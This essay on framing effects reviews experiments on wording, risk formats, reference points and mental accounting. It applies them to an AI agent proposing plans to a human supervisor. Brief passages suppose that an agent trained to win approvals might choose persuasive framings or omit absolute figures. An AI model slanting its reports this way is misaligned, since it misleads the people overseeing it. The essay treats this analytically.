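| Perceived effectiveness | 0.36 higher with positive wording | −0.13 to 0.85 | Low |
| Persuasiveness | 0.07 higher with positive wording | −0.23 to 0.37 | Low |
| Behaviour | 0.09 higher with positive wording | −0.14 to 0.31 | Moderate |

The estimate for persuasiveness comes from 11 studies, while those for understanding and behaviour come from one study each. A low grade means the true effect could be quite different from the estimate. The interval for persuasiveness includes modest effects in either direction, so the review doesn't contradict Moxey and colleagues' finding about surgery, but it does make it hard to generalise that finding to all health messages. Positive wording may make a treatment seem more effective without changing what people do.

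### Correcting for unpublished results

All these reviews depend on which studies were published. If researchers publish the experiments in which the wording mattered but not the others, the average published effect will be too large. A review can estimate the size of this publication bias from the pattern of the results it includes.

One common method compares each study's effect with its standard error, a measure of imprecision that is larger in small studies. A small study needs a large observed effect to reach statistical significance. If only significant results get published, the small studies will therefore show larger effects than the big ones. The reviewer fits a line to this pattern and extends it to an imaginary study with no sampling error:

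```
observed effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

b₀ = estimated effect after correction
```

In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021), McDonald and colleagues pooled studies that described moral choices in positive or negative terms and found an average framing effect of d = 0.50. Correcting for publication bias reduced the estimate by more than half, to d = 0.22.

These corrections are uncertain too. Small experiments sometimes find larger effects for good reasons, such as closer supervision of the participants or a stronger difference in wording, and correcting for this would remove part of a real effect. Kühberger's repeat of his risky-choice meta-analysis also showed that corrected estimates are not always lower.

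Still, the moral-judgment result gives a rough idea of how much the surgery estimate could shrink. The ratio of 1.51 would fall to about 1.20 if it shrank by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale. Then, if 56% of people chose surgery after reading mortality figures, about 67% would choose it after reading survival figures. That gap is 11 points, compared with the 26 points McNeil and colleagues found.

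## Is it a mistake to respond to the wording?

Most decision researchers treat the switches in the last two sections as errors. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that this verdict rests on premises that are often false. Spelled out, the case for irrationality runs like this:

1. The two descriptions are equivalent.
2. A rational person's preferences are complete. Given any two options, she either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
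3. The speaker's choice of description tells her nothing that bears on the decision.
4. So the same option is best for her under both descriptions, and if she picks different ones, at least one pick is wrong.

The conclusion also depends on exact ties being rare, which they are when preferences are complete. If a supervisor is exactly indifferent between two repair plans, restoring one more record under one of them must make her prefer that plan. The disease problem is an exception because both programmes save 200 people on average. Someone who cares only about that average is indifferent, so she can choose either programme under either wording without error.

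Some critics reject the first premise, usually because the description of the certain option leaves out part of its outcome. The linguist Bart Geurts instead doubts that the two descriptions mean the same thing, because someone who says she is glad that 200 people will be saved is not saying she is glad that 400 will die. McKenzie and colleagues put little weight on this objection, since two phrases can differ in meaning without giving the chooser different information. They focus their own replies on the second and third premises.

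### Incomplete preferences

People's values are often too coarse to rank every pair of options. For example, someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 but have no exact price at which she would stop wanting to buy it.

Suppose the supervisor scores repair plans on completeness and speed, and thinks a point of completeness is worth between two and three points of speed. A plan scoring 5 on completeness and 5 on speed beats one scoring 4 and 6, whatever weight in that range she uses. If the second plan scores 4 and 7.5 instead, choosing the first means giving up 2.5 points of speed for one of completeness, and her values don't determine whether that is worthwhile. She isn't indifferent between the two plans, because then raising the second plan's speed to 7.6 would make it the better one, and the choice is still unsettled. If she picks the first plan under one description and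 the second under another, neither choice is worse by her own standards.

Preferences can also be incomplete because two values conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote of a student torn between leaving France to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a rational person in such a conflict should be able to see the problem from each side, and different frames may draw attention to different sides. The damaged database poses a mild version of this conflict, between guaranteeing that some customers keep their records and preserving a chance that everyone does.

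This reply shows that a switch need not be an error, but it doesn't explain why a given wording pushes most people the same way, or make the wording a reason for choosing. It is also a weaker defense of combined choices than of single ones. McKenzie and colleagues concede that someone who takes the sure thing in a problem about gains and the gamble in a problem about losses can end up with a pair of choices that is slightly worse, whatever happens, than the opposite pair. And when an approver's values don't settle a choice, the proposer's wording may settle it. The approver has then lost nothing by her own standards, but the proposer has in effect made the decision.

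### Logical equivalence and information equivalence

The third premise fails if a speaker's choice of words is evidence about something. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which frame the speaker used. Logical equivalence doesn't guarantee this. "The cup is half full" and "the cup is half empty" each follow from the other, but a listener learns which sentence the speaker chose as well as what the cup contains.

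In a 2003 experiment, Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson asked people to describe a four-ounce cup with two ounces of water in it. According to Joyful Public Speaking's *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), a blog post about the experiment, 88% called the cup half full if it had started empty, and only 31% did if it had started full. A listener who begins by thinking the two starting points equally likely can apply Bayes' rule:

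```
P(started empty | "half full")  = 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.31) ≈ 0.74
P(started full  | "half empty") = 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.12) ≈ 0.85
```

"Half empty" is stronger evidence of the glass's earlier state than "half full" because speakers use it less readily. Listeners in the 2003 research were accordingly more likely to infer that a "half empty" glass had been full than that a "half full" one had been empty.

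The same reasoning applies to any pair of frames. If speakers are more likely to use frame A when some condition holds than when it doesn't, hearing A should make the listener think the condition is more likely to hold. If the condition matters to her decision, she would be wrong to ignore the wording.

### How speakers choose their words

In a 1989 experiment, people playing the supervisor of research teams gave a larger budget to a team with 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one with 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie reversed the task to test whether such wording reflects the writer's opinion of a team. Participants read about either a superb team, whose members led their fields and took on very hard projects, or an utterly incompetent team with the same success rate. They then filled in a report to a manager, and were much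 more likely to state the number of successes when the team was superb. A manager who reads "30 successes" therefore has some reason to think that the writer rates the team highly. This supports giving that team a larger budget, but it doesn't show that the difference in budgets was the right size.

Speakers also tend to mention whatever exceeds expectations. In another experiment, participants rolled a loaded die six times. When black came up three times, 83% described the result by the number of black rolls if the die had one black side, but only 36% did so if it had five.

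To test listeners without alerting them, Sher and McKenzie gave people one full cup and one empty cup, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then set out "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". Participants chose the cup that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty one. Questionnaires afterwards showed that they hadn't guessed the purpose. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021) describes a Dutch repetition in which 84% of people who were asked for the empty glass handed over the one they had poured from, and 60% of those who were asked for the full glass handed over the one they had filled.

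None of this proves that such inferences cause framing effects. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Müller-Trede, Leong and colleagues, 2017) tested that with a basketball player who either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. One group rated the player's value and showed the usual framing effect. A second group guessed what share of shots a typical player makes, and those who had read "made" guessed lower. Each person in a third group saw the player's full record, 40% made and 60% missed, along with a guess from someone in the second group. They valued the player more when the guess came from someone who had read "made", although they had never seen a one-sided description themselves. In a second experiment, people who knew basketball well showed a much smaller effect for the player, but they were as susceptible as everyone else when the description was of a medical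 treatment, presumably because they knew no more than others about what a typical treatment achieves.

Outside laboratory tasks with cups and dice, a speaker's wording can be a weak clue to what has changed. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* reports that when Dutch readers guessed, across 16 scenarios, whether the share mentioned in a sentence had risen or fallen since an earlier year, only 58% of their guesses were that it had risen. In the paper's own experiments, people described figures from two consecutive years. They mostly mentioned the larger group when asked about the latest year, but were more influenced by which group had grown when asked about the change. So when a driving school says "65% passed", its wording may reflect only the question it was asked. In Japanese experiments that the paper cites, people who had just seen a photo of a nearly empty glass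 were more likely to call a half-full one "full", and they were largely unaware of the photo's influence. A listener would be wrong to infer anything from that word about what the second glass had held before.

### What people say when they see both frames

Kahneman and Tversky's test of equivalence relies on the chooser's own judgment. They reported that people who noticed their conflicting answers wanted to be consistent, but they gave no figures. Frisch's *True and Pseudo Framing Effects* set out to test whether subjects agree that the two versions are equivalent. McKenzie and colleagues cite two experiments she published in 1993. Of the people who had shown a framing effect on the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in the other said that both versions should be treated the same. The rest, about a third and a half respectively, saw no error.

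McKenzie and colleagues describe three newer experiments that also gave people arguments. In the first, a doctor could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Participants saw a pie chart of the results, which made it obvious that the two statements were equivalent. Some read an argument that the objective outcome is the same either way, some read that a doctor's wording may reveal the doctor's opinion, and others read both or neither. Just over half thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced by the wording, and the arguments made no significant difference.

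The second experiment had people rate ground beef as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% gave two different ratings. When they saw the descriptions side by side, 15% changed a rating, mostly to make the two match. They then judged how reasonable it is to rate the beef differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6, before and after reading both arguments:

| | Before the arguments | After the arguments |
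|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Had rated the beef differently | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Had rated the beef the same | 3.3 | 4.4 |

The average participant thought responding to the wording was somewhat unreasonable, while those who had done so were mildly in favour. They may have been defending their own answers. The question also made framing effects easier to defend, because participants were asked how lean the beef was compared with other beef on the market, which the wording might reveal. They might have been less tolerant if asked how good the beef would taste.

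The third experiment used a modified disease problem. In the gain frame, 71% of participants chose the certain option, compared with 55% in the loss frame, and about a fifth switched options between frames. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), switchers rated responding differently to the two frames at 1.3, and the others rated it at 0.1. This time, the argument against invariance was that a hard problem allows several legitimate perspectives. Neither argument changed the ratings. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments.

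Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, found much more respect for consistency. They asked 110 people, mostly students, which of six standard rules of choice, such as transitivity, they wanted their decisions to follow. If participants endorsed a rule, it might be used to choose a lottery for them, with real money at stake. About 85% endorsed each rule, and only about 10% endorsed deliberately absurd opposites. Participants then chose between lotteries designed to make them break the rules, and the researchers showed them where their choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these conflicts, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

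The six rules did not include description invariance. The lotteries were plain lists of payoffs and probabilities, so there was no speaker whose wording might convey information. A person can want transitive preferences and still think, without contradiction, that a doctor's phrasing is informative.

There are also reasons to doubt the results. In an online follow-up with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the rule that someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery. When people's choices conflicted with the rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether they had endorsed this rule or its opposite. Some participants may therefore follow any rule they have endorsed. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, repeated the study and found no evidence that people regard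 violations of four of the six rules as mistakes. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more demanding rules even when prompted. The method could still give more conclusive evidence than ratings of reasonableness do, if someone applied it to description invariance.

### The gap in the defence of risky choices

Information leakage is well supported as an explanation of attribute framing, but its defenders say nobody has established it for risky-choice framing. In the disease problem, the same frame covers both options, so for information leakage to explain the effect, readers would have to infer something from the wording that favours the certain option over the gamble. Inferring from "saved" that the speaker is optimistic would make both programmes look better.

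The one suggestive result comes from Sher and McKenzie, who gave people complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it by the lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But both groups tended to describe the gamble in mixed terms, as a chance that 600 people are saved and a chance that 600 die. The experiment is therefore little evidence about the standard problem, where both options are described as gains or both as losses. For now, a defence of switching in the disease problem has to rely on incomplete preferences.

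### What an AI agent's wording could be evidence of

It is reasonable to treat a frame as evidence only if the proposer's wording varies with something the approver cares about. The speakers in all these experiments were people, so applying this to an AI agent relies on reasoning from the same formula rather than on their results.

An agent that learned to write from human text might have picked up the human habit of mentioning whatever exceeds expectations. If so, "Saves 200 records" would be a sign that 200 is a good result for this kind of fault. But the agent might instead be echoing the supervisor's question, following a template, or using a phrasing that earned approval during training regardless of the plan's quality. In those cases, the supervisor can learn little or nothing about the repair from the wording.

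Suppose an agent writes "saves" for 95% of its better-than-usual plans and 90% of its worse-than-usual ones. If both kinds are equally common, reading "saves" raises the chance that a plan is better than usual from 50% to only 51%, but reading "loses" raises the chance that it is worse than usual from 50% to 67%. A supervisor could estimate these rates from past reports and repair results, but she would have to redo the estimates whenever the model or its instructions changed. It would be easier to have the agent state the comparison, for example that plan A restores 200 of the 600 records and that similar repairs have usually restored about 150.

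## Choosing the baseline, listing benefits separately and combining costs

A proposer can also influence an approver by choosing what to compare a plan with, or by choosing which benefits and costs to add together. Suppose an AI agent that prepares software releases proposes an extra automated check. Without the check, 2% of releases cause an outage. With it, 1% would. Medical researchers have standard measures for a change like this:

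```
Relative risk             1% / 2%   = 0.5
Relative risk reduction   1 − 0.5   = 50%
Absolute risk reduction   2% − 1%   = 1 percentage point
Number needed to treat    1 / 0.01  = 100
```

The number needed to treat is how many patients must have a treatment for one more of them to avoid the bad outcome, on average. Here it is the number of releases the agent must check to avoid one outage. The agent could truthfully use any of these measures, but each omits something:

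| What the agent writes | What the supervisor can't tell from it |
|---|---|
| "The check halves the risk of an outage" | How many outages it avoids. Going from 40% to 20% is a halving, and so is going from 0.002% to 0.001% |
| "The check cuts the risk by one percentage point" | How many outages remain. Going from 51% to 50% is also a cut of one point |
| "The check avoids one outage per 100 releases" | How many outages remain, because this is the one-point cut in another form |

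The supervisor can work out both rates from the first two statements together, since a one-point cut that halves the rate must start from 2%. It is easier to write "from 2% of releases to 1%", which lets the supervisor calculate the other figures.

Relative reductions tend to vary less between settings than absolute ones, so a team with a 10% outage rate could apply the halving to its own releases. The number needed to treat is convenient for calculating costs. If the check costs $50 per release and avoids one outage per 100 releases, avoiding an outage costs $5,000.

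### Relative reductions are more persuasive

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011) combined 35 studies of how health professionals and consumers respond to these measures. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number favours the first format:

| Formats compared | Seems larger | More persuasive | Better understood |
|---|---|---|---|
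| Relative reduction against absolute reduction | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Relative reduction against number needed to treat | 1.15 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Absolute reduction against number needed to treat | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

The effect on persuasiveness, 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.81), is about as large as the one the Many Labs project found for the disease problem. The review rated the evidence as moderate in quality. It found no overall difference between professionals and consumers, so medical training doesn't seem to protect people from the effect. None of the studies measured what people went on to do, and none included policy makers, whose work is closest to approving plans.

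A later review, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), covers only people without medical training. It compared relative reductions with pairs of rates or the difference between them. In 14 of 17 findings, people were more willing to act when they read the relative reduction, and the other three showed no significant difference. In six of seven findings, people were less willing to act when they read the number needed to treat than when they read most other formats.

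### Missing facts or a framing effect?

Many of these experiments compare descriptions that contain different facts. The study protocol *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* notes that clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug described as halving the risk of death than one described as cutting it from 2% to 1%, although the effect is the same. But a clinician who reads only that a drug halves the risk doesn't know this. The drug might cut the risk from 40% to 20%, so it would be sensible to prefer it.

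The largest effects are hard to interpret for this reason. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking* (Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld, 2013) describes a test at five lectures for Swedish general practitioners, who answered on keypads. 68% said they would take medication to reduce their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%. Shortly afterwards, only 18% said they would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. In a second pair of questions, 86% said yes to a 33% reduction and 16% to a rise from 97% to 98%.

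The second question in each pair gave the missing starting rate, so the doctors had good reason to change their minds. It also described survival instead of death, which can make an improvement look smaller, as it did with the lung cancer treatments. In three findings that Benda and colleagues reviewed, people were more willing to choose a therapy that "reduces the chance of death from 10% to 5%" than one that raises survival from 90% to 95%. Each version gave both the starting and final rates, so a missing baseline can't explain that difference.

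Some evidence also suggests that relative figures have an effect of their own. Benda and colleagues cite a well-conducted study in which people who already had the rates with and without a treatment thought it more effective when the text also gave the relative reduction, which they could have calculated themselves. Perhaps few had done the division, or perhaps they took the extra sentence as a sign that the writer thought the effect was large.

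Supplying the starting rate doesn't guarantee that people will use it. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, dentists read about patients who had a 4% risk of losing several teeth without treatment. One treatment cut that risk by 25% and another by 50%, so they would spare one and two patients in every 100. When asked for those numbers, many dentists who read the relative figures answered 25 and 50. Slightly more dentists answered correctly when they read absolute numbers, but most were wrong in both groups. The release agent's supervisor should therefore get the calculated result as well as the rates behind it.

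People who promote a health measure often give only the relative figure. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of a claim that mammography screening reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%. In absolute terms, deaths from the disease fall from four to three in every 1,000 women. The systematic review *Evidence-based risk communication* reports that absolute reductions are better for accuracy and seem less likely to push people towards accepting a therapy. An agent trained to win approvals might therefore have a reason to avoid giving absolute figures.

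### What the plan is compared with

So far, the comparison has been with doing nothing. The agent could compare the same 1% outage rate with other figures:

| Comparison | Outage rate | Truthful description of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing without the new check | 2% | Halves the risk |
| This year's forecast | 1.5% | Beats the forecast by a third |
| Last year's releases | 0.8% | Raises the risk by a quarter |
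| The best alternative check | 0.5% | Doubles the risk |

The plan looks like a gain in the first two rows and a loss in the last two. If the supervisor is choosing between this check and no check, the 2% matters most. If the alternative check is also available, the 0.5% matters more. Last year's rate is useful only as evidence about what will happen this year. The forecast deserves the most suspicion, because a proposer who wrote it can make almost any plan beat it.

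Tversky and Kahneman tested how much the reference point affects choices when the final outcomes stay the same. They asked one group to imagine being $300 richer, then to choose between a certain gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. A second group imagined being $500 richer and chose between a certain loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. In both cases, the certain option leaves a person $400 richer, and the gamble leaves them either $300 or $500 richer. In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 36% in the second.

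Li and Feldman, in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, repeated this and other classic problems with 1,007 Americans recruited online, after reviewers had approved their methods. The gap was 40 points, slightly more than the original 36. This gap came mostly from the first group, who strongly preferred the certain gain, while those facing losses only leaned towards the gamble.

Another well-known result about baselines replicated less well. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman found that 68% of people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% would do it to save $5 on a $125 one. The gap in Li and Feldman's sample was 5 points and could have been due to chance. However, their odds ratio implies that roughly nine in ten people in each group gave the same answer, which left little room for a difference. The effect may reappear when people are more evenly divided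 about whether to make the trip.

Medical studies have varied the comparison too. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which women with equal risks of breast cancer heard that their risk was either above or below average. Those who heard "above average" were more inclined to choose a treatment to reduce it. Other people's risk doesn't change how much a treatment helps, though it could make a patient wonder whether something about her own case needs attention.

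Benda and colleagues reviewed two studies of side effects that give a cleaner example. People were less concerned when told that a drug would cause a problem in 3 more people out of 100, on top of the 10 who would have it anyway, than when told that the problem affects 13 out of 100 with the drug and 10 out of 100 without it. Both descriptions contain the same facts, but readers of the second may have reacted to the 13 without subtracting the 10.

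### Thaler's four rules for grouping

A plan usually has several benefits and several costs, and the proposer decides which to list separately and which to combine. In *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (1985), the economist Richard Thaler used the value function from prospect theory to work out when two outcomes feel better valued separately and when they feel better valued as a total. He derived four rules: separate gains, combine losses, offset a small loss against a larger gain, and separate a small gain from a larger loss.

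With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, these are the values for one example of each:

```
                          Separate                      Combined
Two gains                 v(100) + v(100)   ≈  115.1    v(200)   ≈  105.9
Two losses                v(−100) + v(−100) ≈ −258.9    v(−200)  ≈ −238.3
Large gain, small loss    v(100) + v(−80)   ≈  −48.8    v(20)    ≈   14.0
Large loss, small gain    v(−200) + v(25)   ≈ −221.3    v(−175)  ≈ −211.9
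```

The first two rules follow from diminishing sensitivity. A gain of 100 is worth 57.5 by itself but adds only 48.4 after an earlier gain of 100, so two gains are worth more when listed separately. Likewise, a second loss of 100 hurts less when combined with the first than by itself.

Loss aversion further strengthens the case for the third rule. Subtracting the loss of 80 from the gain of 100 removes the part of the gain that matters least, which reduces the plan's perceived value by 43.5. If the loss is listed separately, it is measured from zero and multiplied by the loss-aversion factor, which reduces the perceived value by 106.4. The plan then feels like a loss overall, even though it leaves the person 20 better off.

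The fourth rule is less secure, because diminishing sensitivity and loss aversion pull in opposite directions. A gain of 25 counts for more when it starts from zero than when it merely shortens a long list of losses. But shortening a loss brings relief, which loss aversion multiplies by 2.25:

```
Separate a gain y from a larger loss x if:

y^0.88 > 2.25 × (x^0.88 − (x − y)^0.88)

x = 200, y = 25:   17.0 < 26.4, so combine them
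```

With these parameters, separating the gain helps only if it is less than about a three-hundredth of the loss. Thaler's reasoning didn't depend on these numbers, which came seven years later, and he limited the rule to gains that are small relative to the loss. Separating a gain of 25 from a loss of 200 would help if the loss-aversion multiplier were below about 1.45.

### Who is happier?

Thaler tested the rules by asking students about pairs of people whose finances changed by the same total. For example, one person wins $50 in one lottery and $25 in another, while a second person wins $75 in a single lottery. Who is happier? Li and Feldman put the same four questions to 505 people:

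| Events | Answer that fits the rule | Fits, 1985 | No difference, 1985 | Fits, repeat | No difference, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win $50 and $25, or win $75 | Two wins are happier | 64% | 17% | 35% | 52% |
| Owe $100 and $50, or owe $150 | Two bills are more upsetting | 76% | 8% | 42% | 44% |
| Win $100 and lose $80, or win $20 | One win is happier | 70% | 5% | 76% | 11% |
| Lose $200 and win $25, or lose $175 | One loss is more upsetting | 73% | 6% | 63% | 25% |

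In the replication, most people who saw a difference still chose the answer the rules predict, including about three quarters in the first two rows. But many more people than in Thaler's study saw no difference between two wins and one, or between two bills and one. A proposer would rely on the rules for these two cases when listing benefits separately and stating costs as a total, so the newer figures suggest a weaker effect than Thaler's.

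The fourth rule did better than the 1992 parameters predict. Either people are less averse to losses when judging someone else's feelings, or a small consolation has some appeal that the value function doesn't capture.

### Evidence against combining losses

If people could group outcomes however they liked, the second rule suggests that they would want their losses all at once. Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, found otherwise. They asked whether a person would feel better or worse if two events happened on the same day or two weeks apart:

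| Events | Original: same day | Original: two weeks apart | Repeat: same day | Repeat: two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning $25 and $50: happier | 25% | 63% | 40% | 35% |
| Paying $100 and $50: more unhappy | 57% | 34% | 61% | 19% |
| Getting a $20 parking ticket and a $25 bill: more unhappy | 75% | 17% | 56% | 23% |

Li and Feldman also repeated this study. Most people in both the original and the repeat thought that losses would hurt more on the same day, which doesn't fit Thaler's rules. The preference for spreading out gains, which does fit them, disappeared in the repeat.

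Timing is not quite the same as grouping in a description, since two weeks also give a person time to recover or find the money. Another set of questions avoids some of this problem by asking directly how a loss feels after an earlier one. According to the value function, losing $9 should hurt less after losing $36, because it merely extends a loss:

```
Loss of $9 by itself:               v(−9)            ≈ −15.6
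Loss of $9 after a loss of $36:     v(−45) − v(−36)  ≈ −11.4
```

In the original study, 62% said losing $9 would hurt more after the earlier loss, and 12% said it would hurt less. In Li and Feldman's replication, 90% said it would hurt more. The original result reversed when the earlier loss was $1,000, with 50% saying a further $9 loss would hurt less than it would by itself and 33% saying it would hurt more. Li and Feldman didn't find this reversal, as 79% of their participants said the further loss would hurt more.

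These results don't contradict the answers to Thaler's question about two bills and one. Someone can think that two bills are worse than one for the same total and still prefer to get two unavoidable bills at different times. But Thaler and Johnson cast doubt on the idea that people merge losses in their heads. If people don't, an agent that lists a migration's two costs next to each other shouldn't expect the supervisor to treat them as one, so it would have to state the total.

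Splitting a cost into very small pieces can make it more attractive. Thaler predicted that a membership would sell better at "merely 27 cents a day" than at its yearly price, because people tend to ignore small routine expenses. If people count every payment, the value function predicts the opposite. A single payment of about $99 has a value of roughly −128, while 365 payments of 27 cents have a total value of about −259.

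Li and Feldman found that people who saw only the daily price rated the membership 44.5 on average, while those who saw only the yearly price rated it 26.0, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. People who rated both versions gave the daily one 45.2 and the yearly one 35.7, so seeing both prices roughly halved the difference. A supervisor considering an agent's "$2 an hour" monitoring service should therefore ask for the annual cost, which is $17,520 if it runs continuously.

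### From feelings to approvals

In the tests of Thaler's four rules described above, participants judged which of two people would be happier or more upset, or how much a loss would hurt. Nobody was asked to approve a plan. Approval could follow those feelings, but a supervisor also considers whether the benefits are real and who will bear the costs. Listing benefits separately helps with that. "Saves support staff 100 hours and engineers 100 hours" is more informative than "saves 200 hours", and it lets the supervisor check whether the agent has counted the same hours twice.

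The closest result about approval comes from grouping whole projects. Thaler described a company where 25 division managers each considered a project with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three would accept their project, but the chief executive wanted all 25 projects. If the projects are independent, together they have an expected gain of $12.5 million and about a 5% chance of losing money. When Li and Feldman put both choices to about 500 people, 30% accepted the single project and 47% the set.

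This is a decision about a plan, but it doesn't test the four rules. One project and 25 projects are different gambles, so a person can refuse the first and accept the second without contradiction. The difference matters to an organisation whose agents send each risky proposal to a different supervisor. Every supervisor might refuse, each with a good reason from their own position, even though the organisation would have wanted to accept all the proposals together.

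## Counts, ratios and vivid worst cases

A proposer must also choose how to write a probability. If one software release in 50 causes an outage, an agent can write 2%, 1 in 50, 2 in 100 or 200 in 10,000. These are all the same number, and none leaves out information the way a relative reduction leaves out the starting rate. A careful reader could still infer something from the format, since "200 in 10,000" suggests that somebody counted 10,000 releases. In experiments with lotteries and jelly beans, the format changes what people do even though it gives them nothing of that kind to infer.

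### Denominator neglect

Denominator neglect, also called ratio bias, is the tendency to focus on the number of cases and pay too little attention to the total they come from. Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) demonstrated it in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing* by offering participants $1 for drawing a red jelly bean. Participants could draw from a bowl of 10 beans with one red, or from a bowl of 100 with fewer than ten red. The small bowl had better odds, but 61% preferred the large one when it held nine red beans, and 40% did when it held seven. Participants said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. The effect was weaker when drawing a red bean meant losing $1.

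Some of those choices may have been careless. Dale, Rudski and colleagues (2007), in *Innumeracy and incentives*, tested this by adding rounds in which the large urn had the better odds. Students chose between two on-screen urns 300 times. They picked the worse urn 41% of the time when the small one was better, and about 25% of the time when the large one was better. Carelessness alone would produce equal error rates, so the students did have a bias towards the larger number, but carelessness also explains a good part of the 1994 result. Paying the students for each success made them more accurate overall but didn't reduce the bias.

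The effect can also change how dangerous something seems. In 1997, Kimihiko Yamagishi asked students to rate the riskiness of various causes of death. They rated cancer as riskier when told that it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told that it kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first.

Later results are mixed. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed experiments on health statistics and rated Yamagishi's fairly highly. But four of five other findings on whether the denominator's size changes perceived probability showed no difference.

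One possible reason, suggested by Jie (2022) in *Frequency or total number*, is that people cancel the zeros in a ratio when the numbers are manageable and give up when they aren't. In an online experiment, 622 people imagined a business trip to a country of 1 billion, where one person in 10,000 had COVID-19. Each person read that rate in one of nine forms. Perceived risk stayed level from "1 in 10,000" up to a numerator of 1,000, then rose a step when the numerator reached 10,000. The step was small and significant only in a one-sided test.

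A count with no denominator next to it had a much larger effect. In a later experiment, Jie's participants rated the risk at 49 out of 100 when they read that 100,000 people were infected, and at 27 when they read that the infection rate was 0.0001, although both groups knew the population. People who read both figures gave ratings of 30 to 32, so adding the proportion removed most of the count's effect. Adding "1 in 10,000" to the count did not change the ratings.

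The database agent's supervisor might therefore refuse a plan if told that "4,000 requests will fail" but accept it if told that "0.02% of requests will fail", even though the two figures are equal when there are 20 million requests. Pictures can have a similar effect. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a risk looks larger when four colored icons appear alone than when they appear among 96 white ones.

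### The 1-in-X effect

In 2011, Stefania Pighin and colleagues reported that "1 in 12" seems likelier to people than "10 in 120", though the two are equal. They named this the 1-in-X effect. If people always neglected denominators, "10 in 120" would seem likelier. In *Decisive evidence on a smaller-than-you-think phenomenon* (2014), Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues reported five replications, three of which found no significant difference. Pooling these with the original experiments (11 comparisons and 1,131 people) gave an effect of 0.42 standard deviations, smaller than the first estimates but unlikely to be chance.

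In *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, Sirota and Juanchich tested whether the effect extends to decisions. In three experiments, 1,912 British adults imagined either a trip with a risk of malaria or a steroid that can cause depression and hallucinations. They rated the probability from 1 to 11 and decided whether they would cancel the trip or refuse the drug.

| Experiment | Formats compared | Perceived probability | Cancelled or refused |
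|---|---|---|---|
| 1: malaria | 10 in 130, or 1 in 13 | 5.2, or 6.3 | 31%, or 39% |
| 2: steroid | 5 in 100, or 1 in 20 | 3.8, or 5.1 | 41%, or 53% |
| 3: steroid | 10 in 200, or 1 in 20 | 4.9, or 5.2 | 57%, or 58% |

They report that a 1-in-X ratio made the event seem more likely, with a pooled effect of about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.36, 95% confidence interval −0.47 to −0.24). Here g is the difference in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. It is negative because they subtracted the 1-in-X ratings from the other ratings.

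The odds of cancelling or refusing were about a third higher with the 1-in-X wording (pooled odds ratio for decisions 1.32, 1.10 to 1.59). Sirota and Juanchich translate this into 12 extra cautious decisions per 100, but the percentages in their results give about 7.

The third experiment found almost no effect. Its sample was closer to the British population, it put the decision on a separate page from the risk, and it used a larger denominator. Any of these differences could be the reason. A supervisor who reads a plan in the morning and approves it after lunch also decides some time after seeing the risk, which is closer to the third experiment than to the first two.

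The effect also occurs with real money, though the sums were tiny. In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues gave people £1 and had them choose between losing 5 pence for certain and a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. In the three studies that asked only for this choice, 63% took the lottery when its risk was written as "5 in 100" and 46% when it was written as "1 in 20". Outside health and gambling, *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* reports that a 1-in-X format, compared with percentages, at least doubled the odds that people saw a rise in immigration as high.

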